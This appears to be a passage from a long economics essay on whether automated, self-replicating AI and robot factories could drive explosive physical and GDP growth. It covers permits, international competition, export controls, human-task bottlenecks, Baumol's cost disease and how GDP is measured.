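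| Permissive country's share at the start | Others barely automate (r = 0.03) | Others automate, but permits take five years (r = 0.26) | Others automate, and permits take one year (r = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 7 years | 17 years |
| 1% | 8 years | 14 years | 35 years |
| 0.1% | 12 years | 21 years | 53 years |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if any country waived its permits and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. This is right if the country is large and the others ban automation, but much less plausible if the country is small or the others are only a little slower. A country with 0.1% of world output would have to grow about 1,400-fold even in the 12-year case, and would probably run out of land first. Other countries would also have years to notice and change their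 rules.

A head start matters less than a lasting difference in growth rates. If two economies double every year and one starts two years earlier, it will stay four times as large as the other.

That changes if growth speeds up as economies get larger, as Forethought expects. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and one country starts with twice the output of another. By the time the larger economy has doubled, the smaller one has grown by only a third, so the ratio of their outputs has risen from two to three. When the larger economy reaches five times its starting output, the ratio is six.

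Trade weakens this effect, because countries that trade share the benefits of a larger economy. A country or trading bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter, but together with its allies it produces more than half. Other countries could also catch up by copying the leader's technology, which Forethought finds the most convincing reason to doubt that one country would outgrow the rest.

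### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can reinvest more of their output and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. If so, an industrial explosion could shift power away from democracies. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether such states could lose the race to develop advanced AI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

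Looser rules alone could make a large difference. Under Binder's main estimate, if two countries started at the same size, one with no wait for permits and the other with a two-year wait, the first would be twice as large as the second after about three years.

This idea has some historical support. *Regimes and industrialization* uses 200 years of data from most of the world's countries and concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage. It argues that autocrats' different supporters, security threats and policy tools encourage them to build heavy industry. Construction, machinery and metals would also dominate a fast-growing automated economy. But the study covers economies that needed human workers, and an autocrat's ability to control those workers would matter little under full automation.

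Other evidence suggests that autocracies' economic advantage depends on circumstances. Yean (2025) finds that autocracies have performed better economically since 1990, especially in trade, but that autocracy isn't inherently superior. Autocracies gained more than democracies did from joining the World Trade Organization and from economic reforms at home. Their success therefore relied partly on foreign customers, whose governments could block their exports. In *Authoritarianism*, Estrin and Commander (2022) are also sceptical of the popular view that authoritarian governments are especially capable.

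*Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean* finds that periods of extremely rapid growth in developing countries tend to be short and to end with growth falling back to the world average. China's was already unusually long. A country can copy foreign technology only until it catches up, but an automated economy could keep growing by building more machines, so this record is a weak guide to how long such growth would last. It is more useful as a warning that bad policy and political crises can end rapid growth, since robots wouldn't prevent either.

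*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that a slump can endanger authoritarian governments because they justify their rule by delivering growth. Binder suggests that getting their income from robots could make them safer. They would not need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, so they could ignore them, much as some oil-rich governments already can. Such a government could hold down consumption for longer.

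Democracies can also hold down consumption when they feel threatened, as the United States did during the Second World War. An authoritarian advantage in saving might therefore disappear once democracies saw that they were falling behind, though they would have lost some time.

### What could other countries withhold?

A country that allowed fast growth would still need chips, chip-making machines and other equipment that only a few countries produce. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. So a few governments could hold back growth in many countries that would allow it.

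Export controls would be better at slowing growth than at preventing it from starting. By Binder's central estimate, a server with eight AI chips can do the thinking for about 130 workers. Ten million robot workers would need around 600,000 chips, which a determined country might stockpile or smuggle in. After the robot workforce had doubled five times, the country would need about 20 million. Foreign suppliers would then decide how fast it grew, unless it could make its own chips by that point or manage with simpler ones.

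The United Arab Emirates shows that a small country can attract AI investment and still depend on another government for chips. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* attributes the country's success in AI to state support, plentiful capital, cheap electricity and authoritarian government. Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in the country's leading AI company, G42. Yet in 2025 G42 needed the American government's approval to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. Governments can also restrict AI models. In 2026 the United States briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release.

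Large countries would be harder to stop. Forethought imagines that if the United States produced more than half of world output and suddenly stopped trading, output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a country would recover in less than two years. But this assumes that it could keep growing at that rate while replacing everything it used to import, which a small country without a chip industry probably couldn't do.

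Foreign customers would matter less than foreign suppliers. A country that reinvests most of its output can sell its machines to its own factories. It would still have to pay for imports, though, and foreign investors would want to take some profits home.

Cutting off trade is also expensive for the countries that do it. S&P Global reports that restrictions on Chinese suppliers in several Western markets have exposed large differences in the cost of solar power and batteries between China, the United States and Europe. Companies would lobby against the controls, and they might lose customers to rival exporters. Controls would therefore work best while few countries made the essential equipment and those countries agreed on what to restrict. Both conditions would become harder to maintain as the restricted countries learned to make more for themselves.

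### Shenzhen and genetically modified crops

A technology that lets an economy double every year has no close precedent, but two smaller cases show when competition does and doesn't weaken restrictions.

In 1980 China made Shenzhen, a poor area next to Hong Kong, a special economic zone, where foreign companies could invest under looser rules and lower taxes than elsewhere in China. According to official figures, its economy grew by an average of 20.7% a year from 1980 to 2019, doubling every 3.7 years and becoming about 1,500 times as large. Its population rose about 40-fold, mostly through migration, so both money and workers moved to where the government allowed growth.

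The looser rules then spread. China opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investment in 1984. Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a piece of land in 1987, although the constitution still prohibited such sales, and the national government amended the constitution the following year. This supports Binder's argument, but Shenzhen relied on investment from Hong Kong and on foreign customers. China's leaders had also chosen the experiment, so the case is better evidence about competition within a country than about one country undermining another's ban.

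By 2019 farmers in 29 countries were planting about 190 million hectares of genetically modified crops, mostly in the Americas, but the European Union had only about 0.1 million hectares, nearly all of it maize in Spain. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case against the EU's restrictions in 2006, but in 2015 the EU made it easier for its members to ban cultivation, and more than half of them banned it.

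The technology spread without Europe's approval, as Binder would expect, but Europe didn't have to follow, partly because it could import the results. European farmers feed their animals large quantities of genetically modified soy from the Americas. Similarly, a country that banned robot factories could still buy cheap goods from countries that allowed them, though relying on a rival for weapons would be much less acceptable. Europe's restrictions also influenced other countries. When Zambia refused genetically modified maize as food aid in 2002, one of its concerns was losing exports to Europe.

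The main difference is that Europe gave up less than a country that blocked this growth would. Klümper and Qaim's 2014 review of 147 studies found that genetically modified crops raised yields by an average of 22%. An economy growing at 0.59 per year would grow by that much every four months.

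## What if some tasks still need people?

A country that let anyone build a robot factory could still run short of people for the jobs robots couldn't do. Feynman, for example, expects the Autofac to ask a person for help when it gets stuck. If each Autofac needed an hour of help a week, a thousand of them would keep 25 people busy for 40 hours a week. After another 50 weeks, a million Autofacs would need 25,000 helpers, and 50 weeks later, a billion would need 25 million. If the number of helpers stayed at 25, the help per machine would have to fall a thousandfold every 50 weeks, from an hour a week to 3.6 seconds and then to less than a hundredth of a second.

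Feynman wants every answer to go to all the machines, so that nobody has to answer the same question twice. If the number of new problems rose only with the square root of the number of machines, a thousand times as many machines would need only about 32 times as many helpers. But sharing answers doesn't help with jobs that somebody has to do at the machine. If metal shavings jam a million machines, somebody has to clear them a million times, even if everyone knows how.

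### Why human work becomes scarce and expensive

Economists would call Autofacs and human help *complements*, because having more of one makes the other more valuable. How much more valuable depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose people do one task in 20 and the elasticity is 0.5. If machines start doing ten times as much of the other 19 tasks, while people do no more than before, the human task becomes 100 times as expensive relative to the others, and its share of total costs rises from 5% to 34%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the share would rise to 92%.

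Something like this may have happened to radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would soon read scans. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Radiologists also do work besides reading scans, and that work became more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

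### One task in 20

The task model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) shows how much an economy could grow if a small share of tasks still needed people. In a simple version, an economy performs 20 tasks, with a twentieth of its workers on each. Then machines become able to do 19 of them. All the workers move to the last task, which then has 20 times as many people as before. Once there are enough machines to do 20 times as much of everything else, output is 20 times as large.

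If no task can stand in for another, growth stops there. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law: if machines take over a share x of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x). Usually, though, there is some way to use more machine work and less human work. If only people can repair pumps, for instance, a factory can install three cheap pumps and switch to the next one when the first breaks. If the elasticity between tasks is σ and the number of machines is unlimited, the maximum increase in output is

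20^(1/(1 − σ))

This is 20-fold when σ is zero and 400-fold when it is 0.5. In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which gives 72-fold. The table shows how output, measured as a multiple of its original size, grows as the machines multiply.

| Number of machines | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to do 20 times as much of each machine task | 20 | 20 | 20 |
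| 10 times as many again | 20 | 70 | 138 |
| 100 times as many again | 20 | 72 | 336 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 72 | 400 |

A 20-fold increase in output is 4.3 doublings, which would take about 22 weeks if output doubled every five weeks. At Binder's main estimate of the growth rate, 0.59 per year, it would take five years, not counting the changeover. Going beyond 20-fold takes longer because each extra machine then adds less output. Even with σ at 0.5, output per machine has fallen by 31% in the second row of the table and by 83% in the third. If people reinvest a constant share of output, growth slows as output per machine falls.

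So output would reach its limit soon, but that limit would be high. Twenty times today's physical output might well be enough to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American.

### What if the workers can't move?

These figures apply if everyone who loses a job to a machine can do the last task. If nobody can, the maximum is a twentieth as high.

| Share of displaced workers who can do the last task | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
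|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| One in ten | 2.9 | 10 | 58 |
| None | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |

In the bottom left corner, unlimited machines add nothing, because the people doing the last task were already fully occupied. Moving workers between tasks matters most when one task can't substitute for another.

A reader of the 2026 essay *The Economy Is a Graph, Not a Pipeline* noted how specialised modern workers are. An airline pilot can't become a children's doctor in a day, and changing careers gets harder with age. Whether people can retrain in time also depends on how fast output grows. If it doubled every five weeks, the number of people doing the last task that needs people would also have to double every five weeks, which is hopeless if the task takes a year to learn. If output instead doubled every 14 months, after a changeover lasting several years, many people would have time to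 retrain.

In one example, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at about a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity. Output would rise by only 18% if σ is 0.3, or by 50% if it is 0.5. This is a useful warning about how much office automation could achieve on its own. But the calculation assumes that displaced office workers don't move to other jobs, so it describes the first year or two better than the long run.

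### Why Jones and Tonetti expect slow growth

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how quickly machines have taken over work. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share machines did in different years. For American private business, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

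Their model then runs forward from 2020. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines much faster than it improves people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Growth therefore speeds up, but very slowly. In the January 2026 draft, output per person is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 19% higher by 2060.

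The March draft lowers these figures slightly. It also adds a much faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | January draft | March draft | March draft, computer-industry speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Remaining human tasks taken over per year, at the start | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4% |
| How much faster machines improve than people, per year | 5% | 3.6% | 9.5% |
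| Output per person in 2040, compared with steady growth | +4% | +3% | 2.4 times |
| Output per person in 2060, compared with steady growth | +19% | +13% | Infinite, if machines can eventually do every task |

Infinite output is impossible and only means that the model has left out some physical limit. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13% a year by 2040, while the slow case gives 4% and 15%.

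The slow early growth does not depend on whether some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti tried three versions: people keep 3% of tasks forever, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. For the first 75 years, the three paths are almost identical. They eventually lead to very different economies. In the first version, growth falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work, while in the second it explodes.

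What keeps growth low until 2060 is therefore the pace at which machines take over tasks. Suppose that machines are plentiful, that workers can move freely, and that people's remaining tasks shrink at a rate x per year. Output can then grow at

x / (1 − σ)

per year, plus a little for people getting better at their work. The table gives this growth rate for different values of x.

| How fast human tasks shrink (x, per year) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
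|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 (American business since 1950) | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 0.04 (the computer industry) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.8 |

An economy short of human labour would have to automate about a third of its remaining human tasks every year to keep growing at Binder's 0.59 per year with an elasticity (σ) of 0.3. That is more than 20 times the pace since 1950. The elasticity matters much less than the speed of automation. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases growth by 40%, while automating ten times faster increases it tenfold.

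The forecasts are also sensitive to how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number they call Φ. In a simplified version of their model, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^(Φ − 1), and output becomes infinite after

1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years

where g is the initial growth rate. In the January draft, Φ is 1.4 and g is 1.4%, so the explosion takes 178 years. With machines improving at computer-industry speed, Φ is 2.06 and g is 4.2%, and it takes 23 years, although the full simulation takes closer to 40. In the March draft's slow case, Φ is 0.95. Growth then never explodes but creeps up towards 19% a year. So a modest revision turned an eventual explosion into a finite growth rate, while hardly changing the forecast for 2060.

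A small change would also alter the results for the earlier decades. In the January draft, a single 25% improvement in research productivity raises the gain after 20 years from 4% to 22%. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge the weakest part of their evidence, calling the use of ChatGPT to measure automation "heroic". Still, their estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the past to resemble the future Binder describes.

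### Will automation stay slow?

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the forecast because its data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. Earlier machines each learned one job, but an AI system that can learn one physical task can increasingly learn others. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour around the end of this decade, and annual growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links.

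The last point is correct and follows from Jones and Tonetti's own model. The timing is much less certain. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's measurements, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Bayesian Investor simply expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Jones gives self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

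An important assumption of the model is that tasks range smoothly from easy to hard and that machines take them over gradually in that order. A general-purpose robot would break this assumption, because a robot that could do most factory jobs would take over a large block of tasks within a few years. There are few historical examples of this, so the average since 1950 is a weak guide to what would happen. It is a better guide to a future in which companies must still develop a new machine for each job.

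*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to whether weak links seriously constrain growth. The theory is less disputed than this suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, published in 2019 by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, uses a similar task model. It keeps the productivity of people and machines at each task constant, and assumes a path for automation instead of explaining it. In Jones and Tonetti's summary of the results, bottlenecks could restrain growth, but growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

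Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, following Aghion and colleagues. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite by some date. Full automation with unchanging machines leads only to fast, steady growth, as in the AK model. An explosion also requires the machines to keep improving.

In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole is above one, accumulating machines is enough to sustain fast growth. Automating research alone might not be enough, because the automated researchers could invent better machines that still needed people to run them.

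All these models therefore predict fast growth once machines can do everything. Binder argues in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen. That is nearly right, although Jones and Tonetti's slow case does allow full automation after many decades.

### Would the last tasks be automated in time?

Binder replies that even if one task in 20 still needed people, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and that people would probably have worked out how to automate that task by then.

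Binder's argument is more convincing for yearly doublings than for monthly ones, because the faster machines copy themselves, the less time people have to remove the next bottleneck. At Binder's rate, a 20-fold increase in output would take nine or ten years, including the changeover. That seems a reasonable amount of time to solve a well-defined engineering problem, given a huge industrial base and plenty of AI researchers. If output doubled every five weeks, the same increase would take only 22 weeks.

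Rising wages would encourage firms to automate the remaining tasks. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which capital can be either ordinary equipment or robots that do workers' jobs. If equipment receives a third of income, building robots becomes worthwhile when the equipment per worker is worth more than half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. A $10 million robot of this kind would make no sense today, but it would be worth building once there was more than $5 million of equipment per worker. As long as machines can do a job at some price, enough growth will eventually make it worth automating.

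Jones and Tonetti's model already includes this incentive, though, and still produces slow growth. Higher wages encourage companies to use machines that are almost good enough, but have little effect on jobs for which no adequate machine exists. Companies also can't replace a person whose signature the law requires, however much money they would save. But if the law greatly reduced economic output, the government might face strong pressure to change it.

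### Can an automated sector grow without the rest?

*The Economy Is a Graph, Not a Pipeline* challenges the use of Amdahl's law for a whole economy. The 1/(1 − x) limit assumes that every sector has to grow in proportion, but making ten times as many machines doesn't require ten times as much legal work. The author, a manufacturing engineer, imagines an automated core of mines and factories that makes most of what it needs and trades for the rest. Such a core could keep growing even if all medical care still required human doctors.

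The Industrial Revolution is the essay's main precedent. Factories needed workers whom farms couldn't spare until machines such as the combine harvester freed them. Output grew unevenly across the economy, and the mix of what people produced changed.

Only the human tasks within the industries that make machines, metals and energy limit how far those industries can grow. Suppose they employ 40 million people, and 20 million people are available for the work there that robots can't do. If one hour of work in 20 still needs people, those industries need two million at their present size and can grow tenfold. If only one hour in a thousand needs people, they can grow 500-fold, which would take more than ten years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year. These limits are the same whether people do 5% or 50% of the work in the rest of the economy.

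One reader objected that the economy is too tightly connected for an independent core. Almost everything is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so such a core in the Australian outback would have to be about as large as the economy of a big country. At that size it would contain most sectors, and Amdahl's law would apply inside it. The author conceded that the 1/(1 − x) limit would hold at first, but expected that to change as the core made more of its own inputs.

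The objection is strong on the question of size. A core that buys its chips from outside can't grow faster in the long run than its chip supply, just as the Autofacs can't outgrow the makers of their starter packs. But a large, well-connected core doesn't necessarily need people. Binder's tables already include the steel, concrete and copper wire needed to make machines, along with the industries behind them, and still give a doubling time of about a year. Some of the connections would also disappear without workers. As Part 3 of Binder's series points out, a mining company buys lunches and payroll software only because it employs miners.

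Trammell and Korinek discuss a formal version of this idea, which they credit to Mookherjee and Ray. Machines alone make new machines, so their number grows as in the AK model, but consumer goods still need people. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour in consumer goods is one, and machines have an exponent of one-third, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines. If that stock grows at 0.59 per year, consumption would double about every three and a half years. If the elasticity is below one, the need for human work eventually limits consumption, even as machines keep multiplying.

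Anyone who expects weak links to prevent fast physical growth therefore has to show that making more machines takes human work, and that the amount needed rises roughly in proportion to output. Anyone who expects fast growth has to show that the human hours needed per machine can keep falling almost as fast as the number of machines grows. A factory that runs unstaffed overnight is some evidence of this, but people may have to spend the next morning fixing what went wrong.

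### Which tasks could hold back the machines?

Jones and Tonetti suggest that decades from now people may still comfort confused dementia patients at night, rewire renovated buildings, run kindergarten classes, negotiate delicate business deals and play professional sport. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's guesses about what might remain even after full automation, which include childcare, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. Most of these tasks have little to do with making machines, and only the wiring, negotiations and oversight could directly slow the growth of factories.

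Of the tasks that might still need people, repair is probably the most serious, because the need for it rises with the number of machines. In the machine shops described earlier, operators spent between 6% and 25% of each shift resetting the tools. If people still had to do this, one person could look after only 4 to 16 machines. Flexible materials are a related problem. *The Economy Is a Graph* says that people still have to handle bundles of wires, and a reader recalled that Tesla had trouble getting robots to handle sheets of soft material.

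Engineers can eliminate some of these jobs by redesigning the product. Electric cars now use many stamped or rigid conductors that a machine can bolt into place, and refrigerator makers form insulating foam inside the cavity instead of handling sheets of it. Small gains in reliability also matter a lot. If engineers reduce each machine's stoppages from one in 10,000 operations to one in 20,000, the same repair crew can look after twice as many machines. The essay's author thinks that simple incompetence causes much of what goes wrong in factories, and that AI could prevent it by giving every factory the equivalent of good engineers. But reliability won't improve automatically, because bad changes to a process can undo good ones.

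Approval and liability don't have to take more human time as output grows. An official can approve a thousand identical factories at once, as with the batch permits discussed earlier, and an engineer can take legal responsibility for a design that builders use a thousand times. Approval and liability become weak links only if the law requires a person to inspect every copy. Negotiating a contract for a thousand machines doesn't take a thousand times as long as negotiating for one, though a buyer who will deal only with a person he knows may slow the first sale.

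Research may be harder to automate fully. Jones observes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Relying on people for these decisions would slow improvements to machines more than the copying of existing ones, and Binder's basic calculation assumes no new research.

Oversight could be the human task that lasts longest, because people may insist on doing it even when machines could. Suppose a government required one human supervisor for every 100 robots, and 100 million people did the job. The number of robots could then reach ten billion, 500 times the 20 million in Binder's model after about four years. At one supervisor for every ten robots, the limit would be one billion, and the number of robots could grow at Binder's rate for less than seven years after reaching 20 million. The government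 would then have to choose between more robots and close supervision.

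## Would more machines mean a larger GDP?

Even if human tasks don't slow the machines down and physical output doubles every 14 months, as in Binder's main estimate of 0.59 per year, real GDP could grow much more slowly. Its growth is an average across goods, weighted by each good's share of spending, and that share can shrink as the good becomes cheaper.

### A thousand times the goods, 25% more GDP

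Suppose people spend $20 of every $100 on machine-made goods and $80 on things that machines can't multiply, such as homes in popular places, live concerts and care by other people. The quantity of these other things stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5, people will buy twice as many machine-made goods only if their relative price falls to a quarter of what it was. Spending on machine-made goods then halves relative to spending on the other things, and its share of total spending drops from 20% to 11%.

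If the quantity of machine-made goods rises x-fold, real GDP becomes

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/x)

times as large. However large x gets, the result never exceeds 1/0.8, or 1.25. With an elasticity of two, real GDP becomes (0.8 + 0.2√x)² times as large, which has no upper limit.

| Quantity of machine-made goods | Real GDP, elasticity 0.5 | Their share of spending | Real GDP, elasticity 1 | Real GDP, elasticity 2 | Their share of spending |
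|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 11% | 1.15 | 1.17 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 2.4% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.02% | 4.0 | 51 | 89% |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 0% | Unlimited | Unlimited | 100% |

If machine-made goods grow at 0.59 per year, real GDP at first grows by about 12% a year whether the elasticity is 0.5, one or two. Four years later, it is growing by 1.4% a year if the elasticity is 0.5, still by 12% if it is one, and by 26% if it is two. Faster copying makes little difference when the elasticity is 0.5. If the goods doubled every five weeks, most of the 25% gain in GDP would arrive within four months instead of four years, but growth would still fade afterwards.

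The starting share matters as much as the elasticity. Hanson (1996), in a mailing-list post about nanotechnology, guessed that production made up only about 15% of American GDP, which would lower the limit on the increase in GDP from 25% to 18%. But robots could also cook, clean and drive. If machines could supply 90% of what people buy, GDP could grow at most tenfold.

Measured growth in this example also depends on which prices statisticians use. When machine-made goods increase tenfold, their relative price falls to a hundredth of its earlier level, so total output grows by 180% at the old prices but by 2% at the new ones. For each pair of adjacent years, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) takes the geometric mean of growth at old prices and growth at new prices, then links the yearly results. BEA's *Chain-type indexes* defines this method. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, it would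 put the eventual gain at about 28%. The table's 25% assumes that the weights change continuously.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that services such as live music kept getting more expensive even though musicians worked much as they always had. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, gives the usual explanation. Employers whose workers have not become more productive still have to raise wages, because otherwise those workers would leave for jobs where productivity has risen.

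If a barber gives 20 haircuts a day, a carpenter makes 20 chairs, and both earn $200 a day, then a haircut and a chair cost $10 each, ignoring materials. Then new tools let the carpenter make 200 chairs a day, and competition for workers raises both wages to $400. A chair now costs $2 and a haircut $20. Someone who buys one of each used to spend half the total on the haircut and now spends 91%. Making chairs even cheaper would hardly affect this person's cost of living, or real GDP if everyone bought the same mix. The rise in the price of haircuts is an example of *Baumol's cost disease*. It makes nobody poorer here, because a customer whose wage has also doubled can pay for a haircut with the same amount of work as before.

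Binder accepts that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but replies that this doesn't stop anyone from building more factories. That is right about physical output, but the factories' products could count for less and less in GDP.

Trammell argues in an interview with Epoch AI that the problem might remain even once machines can cut hair too. New goods start with almost no share of GDP because they are expensive and rare. As they become cheaper, people buy so many more that total spending on them rises. Eventually people have nearly all they want, and spending falls, as it has for food. At any moment, most spending therefore goes to goods that are still moderately hard to make, even if every good eventually becomes almost free. Trammell would find it strange if this kept growth at today's rate forever, but thinks measured growth could stay fairly low for a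 while even as the world visibly changed.

### Corn and computers

Farmers have always worked with self-copying machinery, in the form of crops and livestock. A corn kernel planted in spring can produce an ear of about 500 kernels in four months. That is nine doublings, one every two weeks, which is faster than Feynman's workshop. A sow can have more than 20 piglets in a year.

Before the Industrial Revolution, the vast majority of people farmed, as the economist Anton Korinek says on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Farming is now a tiny part of rich economies. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that American farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021. Over the same period, farming's share of GDP fell from about 8% to about 1%. The population more than doubled, so farm output per person rose by only around 30%, while average income roughly quadrupled.

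Limited demand was an important reason that farms grew far more slowly than their seeds could multiply, though limited land and water also held them back. The American government has at times paid farmers to leave fields unplanted because crops were so plentiful, and about a third of the country's corn now goes into fuel.

Computers are a better test because their quantity has actually grown enormously. According to Jones, a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet in Jones's chart, information technology's share of American value added stays between about 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025. Software alone is about 2% of GDP, and Jones calculates that an infinite amount of it would make Americans only 2% richer.

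Growth in total GDP didn't speed up either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that recent American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the pandemic recovery. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had expected computing to change the growth rate.

AI now shows a more extreme version of the same pattern. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats American AI as an island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells it answers. The paper measures the island's GDP both in money and adjusted for how much more AI each dollar buys.

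| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GDP in money ($ billion) | 42 | 102 | 251 |
| AI GDP adjusted for quality (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

In two years, the adjusted measure rose more than 700-fold while the amount of money rose sixfold. The adjustment relies on benchmark scores, which may be poor measures of economic value. Even if all the improvement had passed directly into final goods, it would have added only about two percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025.

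Korinek and McKelvey nevertheless doubt that AI will keep following the path of computers. A better chip made people more productive, but people still had to use it, and they had limited time. AI could replace those people. Its price would then depend less on what last year's AI cost and more on what a worker costs, so it might stop falling so quickly. Growth in AI capacity could then appear in GDP quite suddenly. In the example, the $80 of other spending would start to grow too.

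### The economists who expect slow growth

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps it took all those inventions just to keep growth at 2%, and AI will also only help to maintain that rate.

Some forecasts are lower still. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Binder objects that estimates like Acemoglu's essentially hold AI at its 2023 abilities. This is a serious weakness because models have improved enormously in the three years since.

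Rinehart expects AI with general human abilities within his lifetime, but still calls growth of 30% a year science fiction. Electricity took about 50 years to replace older sources of power, and automatic exchanges took nearly a century to replace telephone operators. He argues that explosive growth would require businesses and consumers to adapt immediately and data centres to get permits without delay. That overstates what physical growth requires. Even with a five-year wait for permits on every building, Binder's economy would grow at about 30% a year, and a cluster of automated factories doesn't have to wait for every other business to change.

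Rinehart quotes a deeper objection from the economist Matt Clancy. Income per person grew by about 2% a year in the 20th century, so growth of 20% a year would fit about 90 years of progress into ten. People once went from covered wagons to rockets in 90 years. Most of that progress consisted of new and better goods, which take time to invent and test. Binder's doublings need no inventions because they consist of more steel, power stations and robots of the same kind. But people would probably soon have enough of the same goods, so 30% growth in GDP for decades would also need inventions. Clancy's doubt therefore applies more strongly to GDP than to physical output.

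Despite his doubts about GDP, Trammell thinks it more likely than not that growth will become ten times faster at some point in the next 50 years. He gives roughly even odds of growth much faster than that.

### Who would buy it all?

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* asked who would be buying a car every other day. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. If output doubled 14 times, which would take about 16 years at Binder's rate, each person would have to buy a car every two days for all of them to be sold.

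Factories would make other things long before that, and plenty of demand is already unmet. Binder thinks a more than tenfold increase in output would give everyone a wealthy American's living standard. Even that leaves out things that cheap production would newly make affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. If the economy reinvested half its output and doubled every 20 months, tenfold growth would take about five and a half years after the changeover.

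But a poor family's wish for a better house adds to GDP only if someone pays for the house. Another reader worried that robots would push down wages just as the construction boom raised the prices of energy and materials. If machine owners received most of the income and didn't share it, spending on ordinary goods could stall even though billions of people still wanted them.

New goods are the most natural way for demand to continue. Trammell imagines treatments that stop ageing, which people might give up a lot of other consumption to get. Such goods would start with a tiny weight in GDP, which would rise as they became affordable. Binder expects AI to develop new technology within a few doublings.

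GDP includes investment, so a boom in building machines would raise it immediately. Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If half of GDP goes to new machines and their quantity doubles every 20 months, this alone adds about 21% a year to real GDP, even if consumption doesn't grow.

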